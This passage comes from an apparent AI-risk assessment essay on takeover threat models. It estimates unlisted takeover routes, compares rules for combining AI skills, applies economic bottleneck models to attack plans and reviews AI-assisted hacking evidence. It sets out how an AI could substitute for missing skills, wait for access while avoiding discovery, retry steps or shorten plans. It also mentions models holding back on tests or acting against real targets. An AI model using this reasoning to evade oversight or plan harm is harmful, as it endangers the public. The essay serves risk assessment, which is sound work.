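estimated total = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different routes, so the estimate is that they missed one.

That is reassuring only if the teams worked independently and every route was about equally easy to find. Teams that have read the same papers tend to think of the same routes, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Differences in difficulty have the same effect. Suppose there are 48 routes, 8 obvious and 40 obscure. Both teams find all the obvious ones, the first team finds 4 of the obscure ones, and the second finds 2 others. Their lists again have 12 and 10 routes with 8 in common, so the estimate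 is still 15, but together they have missed 34 routes.

The check can't show how many routes neither team could conceive, because the two lists and their overlap would be the same however many there were. If a planner can think of routes that people can't, the check can't measure that advantage.

The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same route. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* lists four ways AI could gain a decisive advantage: a sudden surplus of hardware, machines that design ever faster machines, AI that designs ever smarter AI, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. Self-improvement, one of TakeOverBench's four scenarios, seems to match the third. The estimated total is 4 × 4 / 2 = 8 if collusion among AIs in powerful positions also matches the gradual transfer of power, and 4 × 4 / 1 = 16 if it doesn't.

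A small overlap is more informative than a large one. If teams with 12 and 10 routes had only 2 in common, they would have found 20 of an estimated 60 routes, too few to treat the combined list as nearly complete. A capable AI model could serve as a third team because it may search differently from people, but it might have been trained on the same papers or deliberately leave routes out.

### An entry for unlisted routes

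An assessor should add "unlisted route" to the fault tree as another input to the OR gate. Nobody knows which capabilities such a route would require, so showing that a system lacks persuasion or long-horizon planning doesn't rule it out. The assessor has to estimate its probability by judging how well the system plans, what it can access and how closely people watch it.

The assessment should also state the level of planning ability up to which the list is meant to hold. The invented figures below show how confidence in the list might fall as systems pass that level.

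| System | Confidence that no unlisted route opens before the listed ones |
|---|---|
| Plans worse than the list's authors, with little access and close monitoring | 95% |
| Plans about as well as the authors, under the same conditions | 80% |
| Plans better than the authors in some relevant fields, with internet access | 50% |
| Plans better than the authors in nearly every relevant field, with wide access | Too low for the list to reassure anyone |

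Tests can help decide which row applies. The designers of a security exercise could list beforehand every way they think a model might break the rules, then count how often it succeeds in a way they didn't list. The count may be too low if the model recognises the test and holds back. But if unlisted successes become more frequent with each new model, the assessor should lower the confidence figure, even if every capability on the list is still missing.

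## Decide whether strong skills can make up for weak ones

Even with a complete list of routes, an assessor has to decide how the skills on each route combine. Requirements are non-compensatory if every skill must reach its own minimum, however good the others are, as in an AND gate. They are compensatory if strength in one skill can offset weakness in another. The weakest-link argument works only for non-compensatory requirements, because a route with compensatory requirements can become feasible while one of its skills is still poor.

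Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, give the example of a pupil solving the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x. The pupil needs to understand both fractions and equations, and great skill at one can't make up for not understanding the other. Few of the skills needed for an AI takeover are so clearly inseparable.

### One formula, four verdicts

Suppose we score each skill from 0 to 1. A single formula covers the usual ways of combining the scores:

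overall score = (w₁s₁ᵖ + w₂s₂ᵖ + … + wₙsₙᵖ)^(1/p)

Here s is the level of each skill, w is its weight (the weights add up to 1), and p sets how far one skill can make up for another. Economists call this formula the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. The elasticity, 1/(1 − p), measures how easily one skill replaces another.

The table applies four versions to an AI that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three equally weighted skills. In this example, an overall score of 0.5 is enough to be dangerous.

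| Rule | p | Elasticity | Formula for skills a, b and c | Score | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 1 | Infinite | (a + b + c) / 3 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 0 (as a limit) | 1 | (a × b × c)^(1/3) | 0.55 | Yes |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 | 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c) | 0.42 | No |
| Minimum | −∞ (as a limit) | 0 | The lowest of a, b and c | 0.20 | No |

The AI counts as dangerous if p is above about −0.33, and nobody knows p that precisely for a takeover. The choice of mean also affects the date. The AI is already dangerous under the weighted and geometric means. If the weak skill improves by 0.1 a year and the others stay the same, the AI becomes dangerous in about eight months under the harmonic mean and in three years under the minimum.

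Choosing the weights is separate from choosing the rule. Giving the weak skill 60 per cent of the weight lowers the weighted mean to 0.48, just below the threshold, even though the rule is still fully compensatory. Under the minimum rule, a skill's weight makes no difference unless it is zero.

The formula also covers OR gates, where any one skill is enough. As p rises towards infinity, the overall score approaches the best skill's score. This is the right rule when an AI could get into a system by either hacking or persuasion.

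The choice of rule matters just as much for real scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rated GPT-5 on ten mental abilities and gave it zero for storing long-term memories. When Fourati (2025) combined the ratings in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, GPT-5 scored 58 per cent on the ordinary mean, 16 per cent on the geometric mean and 0 per cent on the harmonic mean. The 16 per cent is partly an artefact, because a single zero makes a true geometric mean zero and Fourati replaced the zero with a tiny positive number. A replacement a thousand times larger would have doubled the geometric mean.

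Fourati considers the strict minimum impractical because it changes only when the weakest ability improves, and prefers to average the scores over a range of p. That may be reasonable for tracking general progress, but it doesn't help to date a catastrophe, because averaging over several rules doesn't show which rule a particular route follows.

### What tests can show about the rule

Test designers face the same choice when they estimate people's skills from right and wrong answers. A compensatory model adds the skills together and converts the total into a probability of success, while a non-compensatory model calculates a probability for each skill and multiplies them. According to *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026), the two kinds of model tend to give similar skill estimates, so a good average fit is weak evidence for either.

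The models differ most for people who are strong in one skill and weak in another. Tamano and colleagues show that a compensatory model underestimates such a person's stronger skill when the requirements are non-compensatory. AI systems often have similarly uneven skills, so the wrong model could distort their assessments more than it would most people's.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, compared the two rules by testing AI models on 1,040 formal planning puzzles. They found signs of two separate skills, one for judging which actions are possible and what each would change, and another for working out everything that could be reached from a given position. A non-compensatory statistical model with two skills predicted 86.1 per cent of held-out results, against 84.7 per cent for both a compensatory model with two skills and a model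 with only one. The gap is small, but the non-compensatory model also did better on statistical measures that penalise complexity. Larger AI models were better at judging actions but hardly better at working out what could be reached.

This is direct evidence that planning can have a weakest link. But it comes from puzzles with fixed rules and open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, so it may not apply to real-world plans or leading models.

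### The soft minimum

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, use a rule between the mean and the minimum. They had two AI models label nearly 20,000 test questions by how much of each ability a question demands. An AI's margin, m, is its level of an ability minus the level the question demands. A "soft minimum" then combines the margins:

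combined margin = −(1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τm))

When τ is close to zero, this is the ordinary mean of the margins. As τ grows, it approaches the smallest margin. The model converts the result into a probability of answering correctly.

Suppose an AI has margins of +2, +2 and −2, and a combined margin of zero means a 50 per cent chance of success. The mean gives it a 66 per cent chance, the soft minimum with τ = 1 gives 28 per cent, and the strict minimum gives 12 per cent. Under the soft minimum, the weak ability has the most influence, but the strong ones still raise the chance of success.

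Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 after testing the method on 20 simulated agents whose abilities they knew. The average correlation between true and estimated abilities was 0.79 with the mean, 0.84 with τ = 1 and 0.85 with τ = 2. They preferred τ = 1 to τ = 2 because it gave the best result for the ability that was hardest to estimate. However, they used the same rule to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so the test shows only that the method can recover abilities if the rule is right. They left checking whether real tasks follow the rule to later work.

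They then used a geometric mean to compare six AI systems' suitability for 18 kinds of work. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18. Changing p made little difference to the rankings. On average, nearly 12 of the 15 pairs of systems stayed in the same order. The scores only compare systems, and don't give the chance that a system will succeed. The rule for combining scores matters more for a danger threshold than for a ranking, because changing the rule can move every system across the threshold without changing their order.

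### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where an AI uses a strength to cover for a serious weakness. Their main example is a model that can't store new memories but can read a very long text. Users put a project's whole history into that text, and the model works as if it remembered it. Another example is a model that recalls facts unreliably and searches for them instead.

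They call the result a brittle illusion of general ability. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, and too much text can overload the model's attention. They also argue that the method fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Search finds facts in a database, but it doesn't give a model a memory of its own private interactions. They compare an AI to an engine limited by its worst part, and warn that an AI scoring 90 per cent overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

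These are good reasons to doubt that such a model has human-like memory. The model could still be dangerous, because a route to catastrophe may need only something that does the same job as memory. Such substitutes lasted long enough to be useful in the 2025 espionage campaign and in Anthropic's experiment with small models that left notes for later copies.

A brittle workaround for a weak skill could be good enough for a cyberattack but useless for a slow takeover, because failure has different consequences. An attacker who can try a thousand targets may not care if the workaround fails on 990 of them, but an AI that has to stay hidden for a year might be exposed by one lapse of memory.

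### Multiplying all the factors together

Some risk models multiply capability, autonomy, access and other factors, so a zero on any factor makes the whole risk zero. Sienicki and Sienicki object that this treats every factor as indispensable. They argue that this assumption needs a separate justification for each route to catastrophe.

They give counterexamples. A system doesn't have to keep running if a single action has lasting effects. It may not need strategic skill to cause a failure that nobody is trying to prevent. It can also influence the world without direct access to tools if people act on its advice. Multiplying these factors would give a risk of zero in each case.

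Even when no factor is zero, a product of factors below 1 shrinks as more are added, just as a plan looks less likely when an assessor divides it into more steps. A geometric mean avoids this by taking the nth root of the product of n factors, so it is 0.9 for either five or ten factors of 0.9. Like the product, it is zero if any factor is zero.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer an illustrative smooth formula that adds the factors and their interactions, but they have not fitted it to data. The formula never reaches exactly zero, so an assessor who believes an outcome is impossible without some factor has to include that requirement explicitly and defend it. Adding the factors also assumes that enough of one can replace any other. The assessor has to justify that assumption for each route, just as they would have to justify multiplying.

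### What replaces a missing skill

An AI that lacks a skill may be able to buy a service, use a tool, choose a slower plan or run many copies of itself. Each of these uses up some resource, such as money or time, and requires some other skill.

**Buying a service** costs money, leaves records and gives the provider a chance to refuse or report the job, as human helpers can. The AI also has to specify the work and check the result. Huang and colleagues tested something similar by giving a model the results of a task it does badly itself. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on one type of puzzle rose from 57 to 70 per cent when it had a complete and correct list of the positions it could reach. A false list that supported the wrong answer cut its accuracy by 23 percentage points, so an AI that can't recognise bad work may do better without help.

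**Using a tool** requires the software, permission to run it and the ability to set it up correctly. When Huang and colleagues had the same model write a program to list the reachable positions, its accuracy fell to 35 per cent. The model often described the puzzle wrongly, so the program explored the wrong puzzle. Whenever the program produced a correct list, the model got the answer right. The tool replaced the missing skill, but using it required another skill the model lacked, which was translating the problem accurately into code.

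Other tools require less of the AI. Prunty and colleagues point out that if a model is poor at recognizing that things still exist when out of view, a program that monitors those things can make up for it. If someone else has already built that program, the AI only has to read its output.

**Choosing a slower plan** can reduce the skill needed at any one moment. An AI that can't break into a system might do useful work until people give it access. This takes time, and people may discover the plan or replace the AI with a newer model in the meantime. If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent a week, it is about 4 per cent over four weeks and 41 per cent over a year. The slower plan also needs patience, consistent behaviour and some form of memory, so it does little to make up for weak long-horizon planning.

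**Running many copies** takes computing power, energy and a way to coordinate the work. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts have an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. But copies of a model share its weaknesses. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the model can't do the task at all, and otherwise each attempt has an independent 4 per cent chance. The average chance per attempt is still 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to 49 per cent, and no number of copies can raise it above 50 per cent.

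The AI must also recognise which attempt worked, which is easier in hacking than in politics. Failed attempts can also expose the plan. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and each failure has a 2 per cent chance of exposure, the AI has only about an even chance of succeeding before someone catches it.

### Trade-offs and hard floors

A skill trades off if more time, money, attempts or ability elsewhere can lower the level of it that a route to catastrophe needs. An AI can make up for poor factual recall by searching for information. It can sometimes make up for weak persuasion by approaching more people. It can make up for slow work by running more copies of itself, as long as they can do the work in parallel.

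A skill has a hard floor if there is a level below which nothing else can make up for it. Likely examples include describing a job accurately enough for a tool or contractor to do it, recognising a usable result when nobody else can check it, and reacting in time to a live defence. A skill whose weakness can normally be made up for by trying repeatedly also has a floor when the first failure would end the plan.

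A floor, like the list of required capabilities, depends on the AI's access and resources, so an assessor should record both with the floor.

Many skills probably have a low floor, above which strength in one can make up for weakness in another. If the weak skill of the AI that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 has a floor of 0.1, and the three skills trade off fully above their floors, the AI is dangerous, with a mean of 0.67. If the floor is 0.3, the AI can't cause a catastrophe by this route. Whether to use the mean or the minimum then depends on the floor, which experiments can help to determine.

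### Choosing the rule

An assessor can choose a rule for each route as follows:

1. Describe the whole system, including its tools, memory, permissions, money and number of copies. A test of the model alone may miss a replacement that the system already has.
2. For each weak skill, look for a service, tool, slower plan or larger number of attempts that could do its work. Write down the cost and the skill the replacement demands.
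3. If there is no workable replacement, set a floor. If there is one, join the original skill and the replacement's requirements with an OR gate.
4. Where skills trade off, estimate how strongly by testing systems with uneven profiles. Systems that are equally good at everything can't show which rule is right, because every mean gives them the same score.
5. If several rules remain plausible, calculate the danger date under each. The overall score never falls as p rises, so the most compensatory rule gives the earliest date. Someone arguing that a system is safe should use that date.

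The clearest sign of a wrong rule is a system that succeeds at a task after failing a test of a skill the task supposedly requires, though one success might be luck. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to measure AI capabilities, describes a model called DINA in which a question requires every skill listed for it. The model also includes a "guess" probability for correct answers reached by chance or through a shortcut.

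Suppose an assessor expects a system without the required skill to succeed 5 per cent of the time, and it succeeds in 6 of 20 independent attempts. Luck would produce a result at least that good in only about one of every 3,000 sets of 20 attempts. Either the skill test missed an ability the system has, or the system has found another way to do the task. In a safety assessment, a shortcut that keeps working is a substitute for the missing skill, even though a school examiner would treat it as a measurement error.

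The assessor should find out how the system succeeded, add that method to the route and recalculate the date. Until then, the failed skill test is no evidence that the route is closed.

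## Apply bottleneck models from economics

Economists have long studied work in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. Their models allow for a system that may get a step right on some attempts and wrong on others, which a list of required capabilities leaves out. They also help predict which step people will try to improve next.

### The O-ring model

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components. It exploded in 1986 because cold weather stopped its O-rings, the rubber seals between interlocking parts, from working. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, uses the accident to introduce a model of any process in which a mistake at one task can destroy much of the product's value. With equipment and the number of tasks held fixed,

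output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the quality of one task, the average share of the product's value that survives it. A quality of 0.95 can describe a worker who always loses 5 per cent of the value, or one who does the task perfectly 95 per cent of the time and otherwise ruins the product. The second meaning suits an attack, where each q is the chance that one step succeeds. If failures are independent, multiplying the q's gives the chance that the whole plan succeeds.

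If a plan has ten steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the success rate of one step falls to 50 per cent, the success rate of the whole plan falls to about 32 per cent.

Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality within one chain of production. A restaurant can't get the work of one good chef from two mediocre ones. It could open a second kitchen and serve more meals, but the food would be no better.

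Because no q is above 1, the whole plan can never be more reliable than its weakest step, and it is usually less reliable. Unlike a strict minimum, though, the product also rises when other steps improve. Raising only the nine strong steps from 95 to 99 per cent increases the plan's reliability from 32 to 46 per cent.

### Why the weakest step attracts effort

Call the plan's chance of success P. The gain from a small improvement in step i is

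∂P/∂qᵢ = the product of all the other q's = P/qᵢ

Dividing by the smallest q gives the largest result, so a one-point improvement helps most at the weakest step. In the example, improving that step by one percentage point adds 0.63 points to the plan's chance of success, compared with 0.33 for any other step.

The gain also grows as everything else gets better:

| Quality of the other nine steps | Plan succeeds with the weak step at 50% | Plan succeeds with it at 95% | Gain |
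|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| 95% | 32% | 60% | 28 points |
| 99% | 46% | 87% | 41 points |

An AI that fixes one step therefore helps a skilled team far more than it helps a beginner who is poor at the other nine. Kremer concludes that firms with skilled workers will pay the most for another skilled worker. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), applies the same reasoning to automation, arguing that when machines make some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

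The incentive to fix a weak step is strongest when it is the last one. Suppose two of the ten steps each have a 50 per cent chance of success and the rest have 95. Raising one weak step to 95 per cent increases the whole plan's chance from 17 to 32 per cent, and then raising the other increases it from 32 to 60. A missing capability may therefore improve slowly while several others are also missing, then attract much more effort once it is the only one left. A forecast that extends the earlier, slower progress would put the date of the danger too late.

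The effort might not come or might not work, for several reasons. The formula gives the gain from each point of improvement but not the effort required. In the ten-step example, improving the weak step is the better choice only if a point there takes less than 1.9 times as much effort as a point elsewhere.

Who gains from removing a bottleneck also affects how long it lasts. AI companies earn money by removing bottlenecks in ordinary work. If poor long-horizon planning holds back both software projects and AI takeovers, commercial research will ease the bottleneck for both. Companies have no such incentive to develop skills that are useful mainly to attackers. Kremer points out that markets may also leave bottlenecks in place when the missing input is a public good, such as policing, electricity or roads.

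Firms sometimes get around a bottleneck by producing the input themselves. McDonald's couldn't buy good enough beef in Russia and wasn't allowed to import it, so it arranged its own production. Kremer warns that a firm that does this has more tasks to complete, and so more that can fail. An AI that avoided human helpers because they might report it would face the same problem, since it would have to do their work too.

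Finally, effort has to be able to move between tasks. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, covers two extremes, in which workers whose tasks AI takes over either all move to the remaining tasks or all leave work for good. Research on AI probably falls between them. Developers can move computing power from one research problem to another fairly easily, but a chemist can't quickly become an expert in hacking.

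### Weak links in economic growth

Some economists argue that AI will change the economy slowly because of weak links. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. US growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet.

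Some of the figures appear in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, so making it free would add only modestly to output. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, GDP rises by 19 per cent when AI replaces all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of all economic inputs.

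*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a fuller model in which tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Even if every task but one had infinite output, total output could not exceed that of the remaining task. How much this restrains growth depends on the elasticity of substitution. In a formula of this kind, an elasticity of about 0.2 gives the 19 per cent figure, while an elasticity of 0.5 gives a doubling of GDP.

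In a preliminary paper by Jones and Tonetti, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In their model the explosion happens only when machines take over the last weak links.

Their study of the past bears more directly on gating capabilities. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, productivity in the private business sector would have grown 87 per cent less between then and 2023. Most of the growth came from extending machines to new tasks rather than from improving machines for tasks already automated. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

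These growth figures don't show that a catastrophe is decades away. GDP covers everything people produce for sale, and growth explodes in the model only after machines have taken over nearly all of it, but a route to catastrophe might need only ten tasks. Free software might also add little to GDP and still let an attacker do enormous damage.

Jones argues that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks. Society is also a chain, and an attacker only has to break one link. Suppose a country depends on ten services, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of withstanding an attack. An attacker who tries all ten has about a 40 per cent chance of breaking at least one. In slides for a talk with the same title, Jones gives chipmaking machines and the supply chains that failed during Covid-19 as examples of weak links.

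The earlier paper *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* combines weak links with easy substitution, much as the fault tree for a catastrophe combines AND and OR gates. In its model, the inputs to production depend on one another, but consumers can easily switch between finished products. As a result, problems anywhere in a production chain can cut output sharply, while GDP depends disproportionately on the most productive parts of the economy.

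### What happens to the work that remains

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb 2026) models a worker whose output is the product of the quality of each task, and who has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

In an example with invented figures, a worker splits the day among four tasks and does each at a quality of 0.8, so the product of the four qualities is 0.41. A machine takes over one task, and the extra time lets the worker raise the other three to 0.9. If the machine is as good as the worker was, the product rises to 0.58. Even if the machine is worse, at 0.6, the product is 0.44, still higher than before.

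Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating the rest, so firms may adopt several tools together even though each has improved smoothly. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who can take more care over strategy because she no longer has to review documents. He also warns against judging a job by the average share of its tasks that AI can do, because two jobs with the same average can have very different bottlenecks.

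The mechanism also applies to misuse. A person who uses AI for the routine parts of an attack can concentrate on the step that AI does badly, so that step may improve without any progress in AI. An assessor who tests only the model would miss that improvement. An AI acting without human help benefits less from the mechanism, unless extra computing time improves its performance on its weakest step.

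### Chains of automated steps

A firm may give AI a step that AI does badly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a model in which AI can do several steps in a row while a person checks only the final result. If the result is wrong, the AI starts the chain again, so the expected human time is the time for one check divided by the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

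Their main example has three steps:

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check AI's work once | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, steps 1 and 2 take less time with a person and step 3 takes less with AI, for a total of 35.4 units of time. If AI does all three, each attempt has a 26 per cent chance of success (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) and takes 4 units to check, so the expected total is 4/0.2565, or 15.6 units. The firm gives AI step 2, which it usually fails, because stopping for a person to do that step would lose the savings on steps 1 and 3.

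The order of the steps matters too. In another example, two of a firm's four steps suit AI. The firm gives both to AI when they are next to each other, but uses no AI when they alternate with the other two.

Better AI can also have little effect for a while and then a sudden one. In a workflow with one easy step and one hard step, a firm starts using AI for the easy step when a measure of AI quality reaches 0.5. It adds the hard step at about 0.92, and further improvements then save more than they did just before that point. An assessor who judged AI's progress by how much work firms gave it might see little change until shortly before a large one.

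Demirer and colleagues looked for such chains in 872 US occupations, using records of the tasks people gave to Claude. Runs of consecutive AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, which is short but longer than chance would produce. After they allowed for differences between kinds of work, AI was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the task next to it. A language model supplied the order of the tasks, but runs were also longer than chance would produce in 525 groups of business processes whose order practitioners had recorded.

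These are associations, and Demirer and colleagues don't claim that automating one task causes people to automate its neighbour. The data fit the model but don't directly show that firms hand AI steps that it does badly.

In a safety assessment, a low AI score on one step doesn't mean a person will keep doing that step. An AI that succeeds 30 per cent of the time can still be worth using if someone can recognise a failure and start again with little effort.

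### Attackers who can try again

An attacker may need to succeed only once, whereas a factory has to succeed on most days because it pays for everything it spoils. If the attacker gets three independent tries at the 50 per cent step, with no penalty for failing, the chance of passing it rises to 87.5 per cent, and the chance that the whole plan succeeds rises from 32 to 55 per cent. Kremer's model leaves out this effect because it assumes that quantity can't substitute for quality.

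Further tries at that step can't raise the plan's chance of success above 63 per cent, the chance that the other nine steps all work. Repeating the whole plan avoids this limit. Three independent attempts at all ten steps give a 68 per cent chance of at least one success, though the attacker needs the full set of resources again for each attempt.

### When failure ends the attempt

Defenders may notice a failed attempt and stop the attacker. In the next table, the attacker gets up to three attempts at the weak step, but each failure may end the plan.

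| Chance that a failure ends the plan | Chance of passing the weak step | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 55% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% |
| 50% | 66% | 41% |
| 100% | 50% | 32% |

Detection can make a chain of steps harder for an attacker to complete than for a factory. A factory that spoils a car loses one car, but an attacker who is arrested, or an AI that its developer shuts down, may lose every later opportunity. Defenders might also notice a step that succeeds. If each of the ten steps has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plan even when it succeeds, an attacker who gets one try at the weak step has a 19 per cent chance overall, down from 32 per cent.

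In Demirer and colleagues' three-step example, punishing failure can reverse the choice between automating every step and leaving some to people. A firm prefers to automate all three because it loses only checking time when the chain fails. An attacker with a single try would have a 26 per cent chance of success that way, but a 90 per cent chance if people, who always succeed in the model, did the first two steps. An AI without human accomplices couldn't leave those steps to people.

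The timing of a failure also matters. In a second version of Kremer's model, workers do their tasks in order and discard a defective item before anyone wastes more work on it. The best workers go last, because a late mistake destroys more valuable work. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas and another would paint most of a figure, and if the result was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. An attacker also has most to lose from a late failure, especially if it is the first one that defenders can see. An attacker's weakness at one step is much less likely to prevent a catastrophe if the attacker can practise that step in private beforehand.

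### Shorter plans

Kremer also lets firms choose how complicated a product to make. A complicated product is worth more if everything goes right, but it involves more tasks that can go wrong. Firms with less skilled workers therefore choose simpler products.

An attacker can make the same choice. Suppose a ten-step plan would do 100 units of harm, a four-step plan would do 40, and the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible on average.

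| Reliability of each step | Average harm from the ten-step plan | Average harm from the four-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | 16 |
| 95% | 60 | 33 |

The long plan works better than the short one only for the more reliable attacker. Evidence that AI is too unreliable for a long takeover plan may therefore be a reason to look more closely at shorter plans that would cause smaller catastrophes.

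Describing a plan in more detail doesn't make it longer in this sense. Kremer treats a waiter's work as either one task with a quality of 0.97 or three tasks with a quality of about 0.99 each, which multiply to the same figure.

### Reliability and the danger date

These models can support claims about reliability and incentives, such as the claim that private retries make a weak step less of an obstacle. They can't provide a probability of catastrophe, because nobody has measured how often each step in a takeover would succeed, or knows how many steps there would be or how independent their failures would be. Small uncertainties about each step also compound. If a plan has ten independent steps, and each succeeds between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, the whole plan's chance of success could be anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent.

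To use a product of success rates in a danger date, an assessor has to decide what chance of success counts as "possible". Suppose the answer is 20 per cent. The reliability that the weakest step must reach then depends on the other nine:

| Reliability of the other nine steps | Reliability the weakest step must reach |
|---|---|
| 90% | 52% |
| 95% | 32% |
| 99% | 22% |

When the gating capability becomes good enough therefore depends on the other skills. As they improve, the level it has to reach falls, so the route can become feasible even if the weakest skill doesn't improve.

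## Test whether one superhuman skill would be enough

The weakest-link argument assumes that a catastrophe needs several skills, so it fails if a single skill, taken far enough, could do everything. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* defends part of that idea, arguing that the first large-scale harms from AI could come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre everywhere else. A malicious biologist, for example, only needs a model that is good at biology. Marcus makes the same point about hacking in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*. The Transformer article makes an exception for loss of control, which it says does depend on general intelligence, but it gives no argument for the exception.

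We can test both claims by imagining an AI that is better than any person at one skill and about as good as an ordinary adult at everything else. It has an internet connection, a little money and no special access. It can still write a clear email, keep to a simple plan and tell a plausible lie. Sotala's idea of crucial capabilities left open whether such an AI could cause a catastrophe, and the answer depends on which skill is superhuman.

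### Hacking

Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the company gave access only to a few major technology companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let them repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

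Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then build an exploit, a way of using the weakness to make the program misbehave. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

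Mythos's advantage in finding weaknesses was less clear. The number of serious weaknesses on record at 21 organisations in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a code library that people had already searched with other AI tools, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

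Claude Mythos Preview's results on simulated cyberattacks don't show what it could do against an alert defender. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos completed one in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. But the journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute still couldn't tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

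An ordinary person might also get less out of such a model than an expert. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes early users who had to direct the models and check their work. But a person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said Mythos found more than earlier models did, with simpler instructions.

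Most of the 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance companies surveyed by Reuters saw a dramatic increase in incidents in October, according to International Business Times' *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Are Overwhelming Security Firms, Leaving Hacking Victims Without Help* (2026). Many put the increase at between 30 and 100 per cent. The Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had in the first half of the year. India's government cybersecurity agency warned of AI-assisted attacks that triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

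The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) adds that the wave of attacks, which people in the industry call "Black October", overloaded even the ransomware gangs. If so, AI sped up the break-ins until the gangs' own staff became the bottleneck.

It is hard to say how much of this damage Mythos caused, if any. Other developers had similar models by May, and not all security companies agree that the industry is struggling to keep up (Kobie 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). UC Today's *Cyber Apocalypse Overblown?* reports that the company VulnCheck compared weaknesses AI had helped to find, including those from Project Glasswing, with its records of real attacks, and found that attackers had rarely used them. Attackers may not have needed them, since old weaknesses and stolen passwords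 still work.

The role of AI in attacks is growing, though. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of attacks in which someone used AI or probably did. It classifies AI as having done some of the attack work itself in none of 27 cases from 2024, 13 of 80 from 2025 and 79 of 177 from 2026 up to mid-November. It classifies only 25 of all 289 cases since 2023 as attacks that AI ran on its own. Agents have also acted against real targets during safety tests, including a later model in the Mythos family (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

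In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) bases his estimate of the worst plausible harm on NotPetya, malicious software that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017. He thinks the damage could reach tens of billions of dollars a year if tools that powerful became common and defenders couldn't keep up. An attack that shut down power and water plants across a country could also kill many people. The death toll would depend on how quickly engineers could disconnect the affected machines, restore them from backups or run the plants by hand. Defenders can use the same AI hacking skill to find and fix weaknesses first.

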